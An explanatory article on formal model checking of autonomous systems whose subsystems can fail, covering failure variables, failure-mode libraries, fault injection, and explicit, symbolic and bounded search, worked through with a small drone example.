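# Model checking an autonomous system when any subsystem can fail at any time

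## What a model checker does with a model of an autonomous system

Model checking is an automatic method for finding out whether a system, as described by a mathematical model, can ever do something its designers have ruled out. A program called the model checker examines every state the model can reach, and either confirms that the forbidden thing never happens or prints a run in which it does. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis and a colleague in France, proposed the method independently in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), that the first reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest. Hardware makers and government agencies now depend on the method.

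An autonomous system is a machine whose software chooses its actions without a person deciding each one, such as a driverless car, a planetary rover, or a robot that hands parts to a factory worker. Its sensors, brakes, radios and computers can fail at any time, alone or together. A model checker is useful here because it can in principle try every failure its model contains, while a test team can try only some. It is easier to follow how a check works, though, on a machine where nothing fails.

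### Variables, states and steps

A model in this sense is a list of variables together with rules for how their values may change. A state is the values of all the variables at one moment. König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, checked lane-change software that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing for motorway driving. They define a model as three things:

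- a set of variables X;
- a formula I(X), which is true of the starting states and of no others;
- a formula T(X, X′), which is true when the system may pass in one step from the values X to the values X′.

A run is then a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … where I holds of s₀ and T holds of each pair of consecutive states. A state is reachable if some run contains it.

A model of a real system can be small. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a check of the low-level driving software in Alice, a vehicle that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 driverless race. One variable holds the software's mode (disabled, paused, running, resuming or shifting gear). Another holds the latest emergency-stop command from the race officials (disable, pause or run). Two more hold the current gear and the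 gear requested by the path-following software, with three values each, and a timer counts from 0 to 5. These five variables have 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 810 combinations, not counting two further variables for acceleration. Some combinations should never occur, such as a disabled vehicle with a gear engaged, and the checker determines whether any run leads to one of them.

This model leaves out Alice's weight, tyres and engine. Modellers omit whatever they judge irrelevant to the property being checked, partly because a checker that visits states one by one needs a finite number of them. The Bosch and Cariad model has three straight lanes and moves in one-second steps, so it cannot show an error that depends on tenths of a second. König and colleagues still found real faults with it, but they consider it an open question how small the steps must be for a check that finds no faults to mean much.

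### Joining the software to its surroundings

Whether lane-change software causes a crash depends on the road and on how other cars respond to what it does. The checker therefore works on two models joined in a loop, one of the control software and one of the environment, which covers everything outside that software. In the Bosch and Cariad set-up, the environment model gives the planner (the part of the software that chooses manoeuvres) the distance, speed and acceleration of the nearest cars ahead and behind, in the vehicle's own lane and the lanes beside it. The planner then decides whether to start a lane change. The environment model moves every car accordingly, and the new positions become the planner's next input.

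Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give one general rule for joining two models. Each state of the joined model is a pair, with one state from each part. An action that both parts share happens in both at once, and an action that belongs to one part changes only that part's state. For example, two unconnected traffic lights that each switch between red and green have four joint states, including one in which both are green. Neither light is faulty and the danger exists only in the combination, so engineers want to check the joined model as well as the parts. The drawback is that joining models multiplies their numbers of states.

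### Open choices and random choices

An environment model has to allow for the unpredictable behaviour of other drivers. Modellers handle this with nondeterminism, meaning that the rules allow several next states from a given state and the checker must follow all of them. In the Bosch and Cariad model, each of the other cars may take any of 15 accelerations at each step, the whole numbers from −8 to 6 metres per second squared. It may also begin a lane change, or abandon one halfway. With two other cars, the accelerations alone give 225 combinations a second, and about 130 trillion sequences over six seconds.

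The modellers limit the choices available. König and colleagues allow driving much less considerate than in real traffic, but they exclude moves that would prevent their vehicle from avoiding a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 metres per second squared. Without such a limit, the checker would report crashes that no software could prevent, and the developers would learn nothing from them.

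Nondeterminism can also replace detail inside the machine. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) models the steering and speed control of Autoware, an open-source driving system, as a loop that alternates between a control step and a period of vehicle motion. Instead of the actual control law, the model allows any curvature and acceleration within certain bounds. Ishii uses a theorem prover rather than a search through states, but the modelling idea is the same. Any property that holds for every permitted choice also holds for the real controller, as long as the controller stays within the bounds. Ishii monitored simulated drives to see to what extent it did.

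An open choice differs from a random one, though the two are easy to confuse. A simulator that reaches an open choice follows one branch, perhaps chosen at random, and leaves the others for later runs that may never happen. In *Random Testing and Model Checking*, Groce and Joshi (2008) describe a tool they built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that can run the same program as a random tester or as a model checker. Their smallest example picks a number from 0 to 100 four times. As a random tester, the tool tries 40, 1, 79, 84, then 72, 24, 49, 13, and continues until someone stops it. As a model checker, it starts with 100 four times, backs up to try 99, 98 and every other value for the last pick, then backs up further to change the third.

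There are about 104 million possible sequences, but the checker does not need to play out each one. Each pick overwrites the previous one, so a state consists only of the latest number and the count of picks so far. There are roughly 400 such states. The checker needs to explore what can follow from each state only once, however many sequences lead there. Checking every possible run is feasible only because so many runs pass through the same states.

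The case for model checking rests on completing the search, so its advantage can disappear when there are too many states to finish. Groce and Joshi wrote a program in which an error depends on an early yes-or-no choice, followed by a series of picks from about a thousand values. Their checker, which always varied the latest choice first, went through 10,628,619 choices before it hit the error. A version that picked from the thousand values at random needed 13. They admit that the example is contrived. But they were also testing the file storage software for a Mars rover, which had at least 50 billion states even in a cut-down form, and they did not find model checking obviously superior there either.

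Simulation is also more realistic than model checking. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, describe a tradeoff between coverage and realism. Model checking covers all of a simplified model. A simulator samples from a more faithful model, with physical motion and often the robot's real code. A laboratory experiment is more faithful still but allows the fewest trials. They applied all three methods to a robot that hands an object to a person. The results disagreed at first, which helped them find mistakes in their models and in the wording of their requirements.

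*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. The study covered a single robot, and reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one, but the result gives some reason to think that many faults lie in the logic and show up in a rough model. Most developers still simulate. Ishii (October 2026) describes most existing verification of driving systems as testing on chosen scenarios in simulation.

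### Safety, liveness and AG

A model checker needs a precise statement of what should hold, and such statements come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a road vehicle colliding with anything. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the vehicle reaching its next checkpoint. Both are needed because a vehicle that never moves would still meet most safety properties.

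Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle that could break the second kind because of how three sensible components interacted. The planner laid out a path with a sharp turn. To protect the steering gear, the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, so the vehicle drifted off the path. A safety system slowed the vehicle whenever it strayed too far and came near an obstacle, which made the steering limit even stricter. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection, stuck there without having hit anything and never reaching its destination.

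A finite run can show that a system violates a safety property such as "the vehicle never collides", because nothing that happens later undoes a collision. A finite run can't show that a system violates a liveness property such as "the vehicle eventually reaches its checkpoint", because the vehicle might still get there on the next step. The checker has to find a run that enters a loop and can repeat it forever without reaching the checkpoint. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the car stops within five seconds of losing a sensor" is a safety property, because after five seconds the car has either stopped or not.

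Engineers write these statements in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how things change over time. The one that matters most for failures is **AG p**, which means "in every reachable state, p holds". The A stands for "along all possible futures" and the G for "always" (or "globally"), while p is a condition that is true or false of a single state. For Alice, one requirement reads

AG (mode = disabled → gear = 0)

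or in words, whenever the vehicle is in disabled mode, no gear is engaged. The liveness counterpart is AF p, "along every possible future, p holds sooner or later". Some authors write □p or "p is an invariant" for what AG p expresses here.

AG p is false exactly when p is false in some reachable state. A model checker therefore checks a safety property of this form by searching the reachable states until it finds one where p is false or has examined them all.

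### Counterexamples

If the checker finds a bad state, it prints a counterexample, which is a run from a starting state to that bad state, with the value of every variable at every step. Clarke and colleagues call counterexamples invaluable for debugging complex systems, and add that some people use model checking for this feature alone.

König and colleagues used a model checker to ask whether a vehicle running a planner from Bosch and Cariad could ever hit a car in front of it. The checker returned a counterexample seven snapshots long that ended in a crash. The planner tracked only one car ahead in each lane. In the counterexample, that car pulls out towards the next lane and speeds away, while a second car further ahead brakes hard. The planner has no data on the second car, so it treats the road as clearing and accelerates. It makes the wrong decision in the sixth snapshot, and the vehicle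 crashes in the seventh. Tracking two cars, or even ten, would not fix the fault, because a longer queue could pull out in the same way and reveal a stationary car at the front. The vehicle has to keep a distance that allows for the worst case. The checker found this scenario without anyone specifying it, though König and colleagues concede that ordinary testing would also have found it, with considerably more effort.

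Alice's developers found through model checking that, in an early version of the driving software, an emergency-stop command could arrive without the mode changing as it should. The software read the current command only at the start of each cycle. If the officials sent "pause" in the middle of a cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, the software never read the pause and the vehicle kept going. The team worked out which assumptions would make the model pass, including that the software runs at least once for every command. They then changed the real software to meet those assumptions by storing all commands in a queue and processing them one at a time.

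A counterexample may be a false alarm caused by a simplification in the model, but it is a specific sequence of events that engineers can replay. König and colleagues reran each of their published counterexamples in a simulator with the full driving software, and the crashes occurred there too. When a check passes, engineers have nothing to replay. König and colleagues repaired both reported faults in a simplified planner of about a hundred lines, and the checker then proved that the planner never caused such a crash in the model. They say it is currently unclear what such a proof implies for a car on the road.

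Their model also assumes perfect sensors and actuators, and nothing in it ever breaks. Checking a machine whose parts can fail raises three more questions. The first is how to represent failures in the model, which modellers usually do with extra variables that record what has broken. The second is how a checker can search all the possible failures, since each subsystem that may fail at any step adds another choice to every step. The third is how much a passed check shows about the real machine, given what Luckcuck calls the "reality gap" between the environment that designers model and the one in which the machine has to work.

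## How a model lets any subsystem fail at any time

Modelers usually represent failures by giving each subsystem an extra variable that records whether and how it has failed. This variable is part of the environment model, and the control software cannot set it. Its value changes nondeterministically, so the checker has to follow the runs in which the subsystem fails at the first step, at the second step, and so on, as well as the runs in which it never fails.

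### A failure variable and a selector

Bozzano and Villafiorita give the simplest form of the construction in *The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform*. Their tool, FSAP/NuSMV-SA, is built on the model checker NuSMV and automatically adds failures to a model in which everything works. Their teaching example is a circuit with two input bits. Each bit goes through a component that copies it, and an adder sums the two copies modulo two, so that 1 plus 1 gives 0. They then let the copying component fail by inverting its bit.

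To add this failure, the tool removes the line that sets the component's output equal to its input and inserts four definitions. In plain notation they are:

- **nominal** = input
- **flipped** = not nominal
- **output** = nominal if failure = none, and flipped if failure = inverted
- **next failure** = none or inverted if failure = none now, and inverted if failure = inverted now

The definition of *output* selects either the normal value or the corrupted one. The adder reads only *output*, so its definition doesn't change. The last line defines how the failure variable changes. At each step while the component works, the variable can either stay at "none" or change to "inverted", and the model doesn't determine which. In the model, "can fail at any time" means only that this choice is open at every such step.

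The printed code gives the failure variable no starting value. NuSMV lets such a variable start with any of its possible values, so a check of this code would also cover runs in which a bit was already corrupted before the first step. To make every run begin with a working machine, a modeller adds the condition failure = none to I(X), the formula that defines the starting states.

Failure variables are ordinary variables, so requirements can mention them. Bozzano and Villafiorita write one requirement that the sum is 0 whenever both input bits are 0. The original circuit meets it, but the circuit with failures does not, because inverting one bit changes the sum to 1. Another requirement is that whenever two zeros add up to 1, at least one of the bits is inverted. It holds as long as only the bits can fail. If both bits are inverted, the adder sums 1 and 1 and still gets the right answer,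 0, so an engineer who tested only with both bits failing would see nothing wrong.

Computer Things' *Adversarial Nondeterminism* (2021) compares such an open choice to a tic-tac-toe opponent who plays every possible reply, each on its own copy of the board, and needs to win on only one. The checker likewise determines whether a danger is possible, not how likely it is, so two rare failures in the same second count as much as one common failure.

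The tool also divides the work between design engineers and safety engineers. A design engineer writes the model without failures and uses it to check that the system does its job. A safety engineer then chooses which variables can go wrong, and how, and the tool generates what Bozzano and Villafiorita call the extended system model. If the design changes, the tool can insert the same failures again. The industrial engineers who tried the tool found it helpful to show that a dangerous state was unreachable with the failures disabled. If the state becomes reachable in the extended model, the failures are responsible.

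Replacing a component's normal output with a faulty one works better for sensors and signals than for pipes and shafts, a problem Bozzano and Villafiorita encountered with aircraft systems. A selector on a component's output changes only what later components receive. But a leak can lower the pressure in a whole pipe, including upstream of the leak, and a failed engine can send mechanical forces back up the chain of components. The modeller has to represent these backward effects separately, and the checker will miss any that the modeller leaves out.

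### Libraries of failure modes

A failure mode is one way a subsystem can fail. The standard library in FSAP/NuSMV-SA has modes called stuck-at, random output, inverted and glitch (in ordinary engineering use, a momentary wrong value), and users can add their own. The aircraft study also used a ramp-down mode, in which the speed of a mechanical part falls to a given value.

The same group in Trento later replaced the tool with xSAP, which Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015), in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, describe as having a more general library. Boeing has used it on an industrial-size case study. Other design tools can call it too, among them the CHESS toolset, as *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) explains. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *xSAP User Manual* (2019) defines a failure mode by the value the output takes when the failure begins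 and the value it takes while the failure lasts. These are some of the modes:

| Failure mode in xSAP | Output when the failure begins | Output while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a value | the chosen value | the same value |
| Frozen | the last normal value | unchanged |
| Inverted | the opposite of the last normal value | unchanged |
| Random by value | any value | unchanged |
| Random by reference | any value | any value, chosen afresh at each step |
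| Erroneous by reference | any value except the correct one | any value except the correct one, at each step |
| Ramp-down | the last normal value | lower by a fixed amount each step, down to a limit |

"Inverted" means different things in FSAP/NuSMV-SA and xSAP. Suppose a bit fails while it reads 0, and the correct values from then on are 0, 0, 1, 1. In FSAP/NuSMV-SA the failed bit gives 1, 1, 0, 0, because it inverts each new value. In xSAP it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, because it inverts the last normal value and sticks there. Software that recognises a dead sensor by its unchanging signal might pass a check with the xSAP version and fail one with the older FSAP/NuSMV-SA version.

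A modeller who does not know how a sensor will break can choose "random by reference". This mode puts no constraint on the output, so it includes everything that a stuck, frozen or inverted sensor could do. If a safety property holds with a random sensor, it also holds with those faults. However, the mode can cause false alarms, because the modelled sensor may jump between the ends of its range at every step, which the real one may be unable to do. As a compromise, some xSAP modes restrict the output to values within a set margin of the correct one, or to values outside it.

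### Permanent and transient failures

In FSAP/NuSMV-SA, as Bozzano and Villafiorita describe it, every failure was permanent. The last of the four definitions ensures this, because once a component's failure variable is "inverted", it must keep that value. To make the failure transient, a modeller changes the definition so that the variable may also go back to "none".

xSAP keeps the effect of a failure apart from its duration, so a user can combine any effect with any of three patterns in time. A permanent failure never ends. A transient failure may end at any step, again by an open choice. A third kind ends when a counter reaches a set number of steps. xSAP has no mode called "glitch", but a modeller can build one by giving a random output a short counter.

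The manual's main example is an electrical network with three generators, six circuit breakers and three buses, which are the lines that carry power to users. The generators fail by switching off permanently, while the circuit breakers fail by sticking open or closed and may recover. The modeller can also specify which failures may turn into others. In this network, a breaker stuck open may become stuck closed.

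When a failure is transient, the bad state it leads to may contain no trace of it. A sensor might fail for one step, mislead the software and then recover, and the accident might come ten steps later, when the failure variable is back at "none". xSAP therefore adds a history variable for each failure, which becomes true when the failure first occurs and stays true. The manual also provides for latent failures, where a part may already have failed before the mission begins.

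Transient failures also limit what engineers can reasonably require of a system. Wayne's *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, which uses the modeling language TLA+, divides a model into a machine that the engineer controls and a world outside the engineer's control. In its example, the machine changes a number between 0 and 10 by one at each step, and should bring it into the range from 2 to 4 and keep it there. The machine succeeds if the world doesn't interfere. When the world can set the number to anything at any step, the checker finds a run in which the number alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even a machine that can jump straight into the range fails, because the world can always undo the jump.

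Wayne's remedy is to weaken the requirement so that the number has to settle only if the world interferes a finite number of times. The checker passed this version, but only because the requirement never applied. The world could set any value, so each of the machine's moves also counted as a possible move of the world. The machine never stops moving, so the world's interference never counted as finite. Markus Kuppe, the checker's head developer, noticed the mistake. Wayne then excluded the machine's moves from the count, and the requirement still held when it did apply.

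The same problem can arise when a model assumes that failures are finite or rare, so it is worth checking that at least one run satisfies the assumption. Permanent failures need no such assumption, because ten subsystems that never recover can fail at most ten times in a run of any length. After the last failure, the failure variables stop changing and the software has all the time it needs to respond.

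### Failures with a common cause

One event can cause several subsystems to fail. Bittner and colleagues give the example of debris from a burst engine, which may disable several parts of an aircraft at once. xSAP lets the modeller define such an event, called a common cause, by listing the failures that may follow and the range of steps within which each may occur. In one example from the manual, the first generator fails and the second follows between one and three steps later. The model also leaves the exact delay open. If a listed failure has become impossible, for example because the valve that would stick has already exploded, the event can still occur without it.

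A model without common causes usually still covers these accidents. If each generator has its own failure variable and may fail at any step, the checker already explores the runs in which both fail in the same step and the runs in which one fails two steps after the other, so adding the common cause produces no new pattern of broken generators.

A common cause can reduce the number of separate events needed to cut power. In the manual's network, it takes at least three separate failures to leave a bus without power, and losing all three generators is one way. If a common cause can disable two of the generators, that event and the failure of the third generator are enough. This matters a great deal to an engineer checking whether the network survives any two failures. Common causes also affect estimates of likelihood, because the probability of a joint failure is typically much higher than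 the product of the separate probabilities.

### A separate agent that injects failures

The Trento construction puts the failure variable beside the component it affects. *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance* (Ezekiel and Lomuscio, 2009) instead uses a separate part of the model to control when failures happen. The model is made of agents, each with its own states and permitted actions, and all the agents move together at each tick of a clock.

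The model includes an extra agent, the fault injector, with two possible actions, "inject" and "don't inject". The agent that may fail follows its original rules when the injector does not inject, and altered rules when it does. Suppose the agent would normally set a variable to 0. With an inverting failure, it sets the variable to 1. With a stuck-at failure, it leaves the variable unchanged, and with a random failure, it may set either value.

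The injector's state has two parts. The first records whether failures can occur in this run, which the model chooses at the start and never changes. The second records whether the injector is injecting at the current tick. In runs where failures can occur, the injector can either inject or not at every tick, so the failure may come and go.

A single model therefore contains all the runs of the healthy machine as well as those of the faulty one, and engineers can put different questions to it:

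- **AG p** requires p to hold whatever fails.
- **AG (¬fault → p)** requires p to hold in the runs where failures cannot occur.
- **AG (injected → AF p)** requires that after every injection, p holds sooner or later.

The recovery requirement has the difficulty Wayne found, because the injector may keep injecting faults forever. Ezekiel and Lomuscio also give a weaker form, which requires only that after each injection, p holds in some possible future. This form is easier to satisfy but shows less, because a machine that recovers only by luck would pass.

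In a later paper, Ezekiel and Lomuscio, in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, give each failure its own injector and a choice of timings. The injector can act:

- constantly;
- randomly;
- from a random start;
- until a random stop;
- after a particular action has occurred, or until it has.

Engineers can combine these options. For instance, a failure might begin at some point after a vehicle starts its descent and end later. Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues used injectors of this kind on a model of Autosub6000, a deep-diving research submarine, in *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*.

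"Random" in this list means an open choice, without probabilities. An injector that can act or not at every tick therefore covers all the other timings, including a failure right after a particular action. The more specific options remove runs from the search, so engineers can find out which timings are enough to cause trouble and exclude those they consider impossible.

The difference between the injector and the selector matters for transient failures. In the circuit from Trento, the normal value still exists behind the selector, so the correct output would return at once if the failure could end. Ezekiel and Lomuscio's altered rules change the agent's own variable, so the wrong value stays in memory after the injection ends, until a later step overwrites it. The selector is therefore closer to a loose connection, while the altered rules are closer to a corrupted memory cell.

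### A drone with two subsystems that can fail

A small drone is enough to show how failure variables and control software work together. It has a navigation unit and a radio link to its operator, and either can fail permanently. The model has four variables:

- *mode*, which is Fly, Return or Land;
- *navigation*, which is working or failed;
- *link*, which is working or failed;
- *breach*, a flag that is false or true.

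These variables have 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations of values. Every run starts in Fly, with both subsystems working and the flag false. At each step, a working subsystem may keep working or fail, and a failed one stays failed. Both may fail in the same step.

The control software chooses the next mode from the present values:

| Mode now | Navigation now | Link now | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
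| Fly | failed | working or failed | Land |
| Fly | working | failed | Return |
| Fly | working | working | Fly |
| Return | working or failed | working or failed | Return |
| Land | working or failed | working or failed | Land |

In Fly, the software checks navigation first. A drone that cannot determine its position should land where it is, whether or not the link works. If only the link has failed, the drone can still navigate home, so it returns. The design error is in the row for Return, where the software ignores navigation, so a drone on its way home keeps going even if navigation fails. The model leaves out the drone's arrival, so Return and Land never end.

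The safety requirement is that a drone without navigation must start to land at the next step. This concerns two consecutive states, while AG p needs a condition that is true or false of a single state. The flag bridges the gap:

next breach = breach or (navigation = failed and next mode ≠ Land)

The flag, breach, becomes true if navigation has failed and the software chooses any mode except Land. It then stays true whatever happens later. The rule refers to the next mode because the software can react only after the failure. If navigation fails while the drone is in Fly, the drone flies without navigation for one state. The next mode is Land, so the flag stays false. The whole requirement is now AG ¬breach.

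### Why "at any time" costs less than it seems

Over a flight of 100 steps, each of the drone's two subsystems fails at one step or not at all. This gives 101 possibilities for each subsystem and 101 × 101 = 10,201 failure histories for the pair, but the two failure variables have only four combinations of values.

The gap widens quickly with more subsystems. Ten subsystems with permanent failures have 101¹⁰ failure histories over 100 steps, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰. Simulating all of them at a billion per second would take about 3,500 years. The ten failure variables have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Over 1,000 steps, the number of histories rises to about 10³⁰, while the number of combinations stays at 1,024.

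Many different runs lead to the same state, as in Groce and Joshi's number-picking program. If navigation fails at step 3 in one run and at step 90 in another, its value afterwards is "failed" in both. If all the other variables match too, the two runs have reached the same state.

This merging preserves the order and timing of failures only to the extent that they have changed some variable. If the drone's navigation fails well before its link, the drone is in Land when both have failed, but if the link fails well before navigation, it is in Return. The checker treats these as separate states because the modes differ, even though the failure variables are the same.

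The checker also has to follow the steps between combinations. If failures are permanent, each subsystem can do one of three things in a step: keep working, fail, or stay failed. Ten subsystems therefore have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible steps between combinations. If failures are transient, a subsystem can also recover, which raises the number to 4¹⁰, or about a million. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories over 100 steps, roughly 10³⁰¹, but still only 1,024 combinations.

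Modeling failures in more detail increases the number of combinations. If each subsystem can fail in two different modes, its failure variable has three values, and ten subsystems have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If instead each failure lasts exactly five steps, the model has to count the steps, so each subsystem has six possible conditions and ten subsystems have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. A timer can therefore produce far more combinations than letting subsystems recover at any step, even though free recovery allows more histories.

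The number of combinations thus depends on the number of subsystems, not on the number of steps in a run. Each additional subsystem at least doubles it, and 30 subsystems have about 1.07 billion combinations even if each can fail in only one way, permanently. Any of these combinations may occur with many different states of the control software and its surroundings.

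## How the search covers every failure history

A model checker only needs to find every reachable state to cover every failure history. Some checkers visit the states one at a time, and others handle large sets of states as formulas. A checker can also give a solver a single formula that describes every run of a certain length. The model of the drone with a navigation unit and a radio link is small enough that a reader can follow all three methods by hand.

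### Visiting states one at a time

An explicit-state search keeps a list of the states it has seen and a queue of the states whose successors it has yet to compute. It works like this:

1. Put the starting states on the list and in the queue.
2. Take the first state out of the queue and compute every state that can follow it in one step.
3. Discard the successors that are already on the list. Add the others to the list and to the end of the queue.
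4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a state breaks the safety property or the queue is empty.

*VeriNC* (2026) describes a search of this kind for model checking networks whose switches also do some of the computing. The checker adds new states to the end of the queue, so it finds states in breadth-first order: all those one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on.

The drone starts in Fly with nothing broken. In the first step, neither subsystem may fail, or either one, or both, so the starting state has four successors. One of them is the starting state again, and the other three are new. The whole search gives:

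| Steps from the start | New states | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fly, nothing failed | 1 |
| 1 | Fly, navigation failed; Fly, link failed; Fly, both failed | 3 |
| 2 | Land, navigation failed; Land, both failed; Return, link failed; Return, both failed | 4 |
| 3 | Return, both failed, breach | 1 |

The only successor of the breach state is itself, so a search that continued past the breach would end there. It would have computed 16 successors and found nine different states, out of 24 combinations of values. The counterexample is the run that leads to the ninth:

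| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Fly | Fly | Return | Return |
| Navigation | working | working | failed | failed |
| Link | working | failed | failed | failed |
| Breach | false | false | false | true |

The link fails first, and the software responds by choosing Return. Navigation fails in that same step, too late to affect the choice. The software then stays in Return without navigation, and the third step sets the breach flag.

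If navigation fails first, the software switches to Land and never leaves it, so a later link failure changes nothing. If both fail at once, the drone also lands, because in Fly the software checks navigation before the link. A tester who broke each subsystem alone, and then both together, would find nothing wrong.

The repair makes the software choose Land when navigation fails in Return. The state "Return, both failed" then leads to "Land, both failed", which is already on the list. The search ends with eight reachable states and no breach, so AG ¬breach holds.

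Checkers differ in when they stop and in what order they search. *Constraint-Driven Modeling Enabling Dual Model Checking and Simulation for Discrete Event Systems* (2026) describes one that stops at the first unsafe state unless users set it to continue and list them all. It finds each state's successors by putting an ordinary simulator into that state and running it for one cycle with each possible input. SPIN, a checker for communication protocols, searches depth-first, according to *Partial-Order Package for SPIN*. Like Groce and Joshi's checker, it follows one run as far as it can, then goes back to the most recent choice with an untried option.

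A depth-first search covers the same states but may return a longer counterexample. If it always tries "nothing more breaks" first, it finds a four-step breach in which the drone spends an extra step flying home before its navigation fails. Breadth-first search always finds a shortest counterexample, which is usually easier to understand.

### Why merging equal states loses no history

The drone has 10,201 failure histories over 100 steps. In 4,851 of them, the link fails, navigation fails later, and the breach follows by step 100. All 4,851 pass through the state "Return, both failed". The checker computes what follows from that state once and discards every later arrival there.

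This is safe because what can happen next depends only on the present state. Suppose that some run, with any failures at any times, leads to a bad state. The run's first state is on the list because the checker put every starting state there. Before the queue is empty, the checker computes all the successors of every listed state, so each later state of the run is added too, including the bad state at the end. If the queue is empty and the list contains no bad state, no such run exists.

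*An Exact 93-Move Solution to a Nonlocal Crystal-Exchange Puzzle* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that a puzzle has no solution shorter than 93 moves. If the search reaches a position a second time, it can drop the later arrival, because that arrival took at least as many moves as the first and can continue only in the same ways.

The argument holds only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the drone's real software counted the seconds since it lost the link and landed after 60, a model without that counter would treat different situations as the same state. The search cannot detect this omission. The state may also have to record past events so that the requirement can be checked, which is why the drone model has a breach flag.

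*UFO3* (2025) shows how much work merging can save on a real program. It reports using the model checker TLC to check software that assigns tasks to devices, limited to three tasks and three devices. TLC generated 93,633 states, of which only 7,168 were distinct. It reached each distinct state about 13 times on average but examined what followed from it only once.

TLC saves memory by storing a short number computed from each state, called a fingerprint, instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC wrongly discards one of them, along with any states reachable only through it. The search is therefore not strictly exhaustive, but TLC estimated the probability of such an error at 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the whole run, which is small enough to ignore compared with the risk of a mistake in the model.

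### Searching whole sets of states

Visiting states one at a time becomes slow when many subsystems can fail. If the drone had 30 subsystems instead of two, its starting state alone would have over a billion successors, one for each combination of failures. Symbolic model checking instead represents a set of states by a formula that is true of exactly those states, and computes the successors of the whole set in one operation. A short formula can represent all the successors of the starting state, because they are the states in which the mode is Fly and there is no breach.

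The checker starts from R₀, the formula for the starting states, and uses T(X, X′), the formula for the permitted steps, to compute

Rₙ₊₁(X′) = Rₙ(X′) or, for some X, both Rₙ(X) and T(X, X′)

In words, the new set contains every state in the old set and every state that can follow one of them. The checker repeats this until the set stops growing. On the drone, the sets are:

| Set | States it contains | Number |
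|---|---|---|
| R₀ | Fly, nothing failed, no breach | 1 |
| R₁ | Fly, no breach | 4 |
| R₂ | no breach, and either Fly, or Land with navigation failed, or Return with the link failed | 8 |
| R₃ | R₂, and Return with both failed and a breach | 9 |
| R₄ | the same as R₃ | 9 |

R₁ contains four times as many states as R₀, but its description is shorter. With 30 subsystems, the description would cover over a billion states without getting any longer.

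The checker must store these formulas compactly and quickly determine whether two of them are equal. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) used binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant had developed a few years earlier. Such a diagram is a flowchart for a yes-or-no question. Each box tests one variable, and its two exits lead to further boxes or to an answer. The tests always come in the same order, and identical parts of the chart appear only once. For a given order of variables, each formula has exactly one diagram, so the checker can immediately determine whether the latest set matches the previous one.

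Suppose a machine has two pumps, each with a backup, and loses pressure if any pump and its backup both fail. The four failure variables have 16 combinations, and the machine loses pressure in seven of them. A diagram that tests each pump together with its backup needs only four boxes. For ten pumps with backups, it needs 20 boxes, although there are about a million combinations.

The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. If the diagram tests all ten main pumps before any backup, it needs 2,046 boxes, because it has to keep track of which main pumps have failed. Checkers can search for a good order automatically, but some formulas have no compact diagram in any order.

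Burch and colleagues checked models with more than 10²⁰ states, when explicit searches in the literature had reached at most 10⁸. They attributed this to regularity, since a system built from many similar parts is often much simpler than its number of states suggests. They also warned that decision diagrams do not always prevent state explosion. The method works well for failure variables when subsystems fail independently, because "any combination of these may have failed" is a very short formula. It works less well when the software reacts differently to each combination, because the formula must then include all those reactions.

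### One formula for a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking leaves out the set of reachable states and asks only whether a violation can occur within k steps. Heljanko, in *Bounded Model Checking Tutorial, Part I*, traces the method to a 1999 paper by Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu. The checker makes k + 1 copies of all the variables, X₀ to Xₖ, one for each moment of the run, and writes a single formula:

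I(X₀) ∧ T(X₀, X₁) ∧ … ∧ T(Xₖ₋₁, Xₖ) ∧ (¬p(X₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(Xₖ))

Values make this formula true exactly when they describe a run that starts correctly, follows the model's rules at each step, and breaks the property p somewhere. The checker passes the formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The failure variables are among the unknowns, so the solver works out both when each subsystem has to fail and what happens in the rest of the run.

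With k = 2, the drone's formula has no solution. With k = 3, there are four copies of the state and 24⁴ = 331,776 ways to fill them in. Only one makes the formula true, and it is the counterexample that the explicit search found. The solver finds it without trying all 331,776 by fixing a few values, deriving what must follow from them, and backing up when it reaches a contradiction.

A solver can often find a short counterexample in a model that is too large for decision diagrams. Bozzano and Villafiorita describe satisfiability methods as typically very effective for finding bugs but incomplete, because they explore only an initial part of the state space. Some solvers can also reason about arithmetic. Bittner and colleagues explain that xSAP uses these solvers to analyse models with infinitely many states, which its predecessor could not do. A modeller can then represent pressure or speed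 as a real number instead of dividing it into a few steps.

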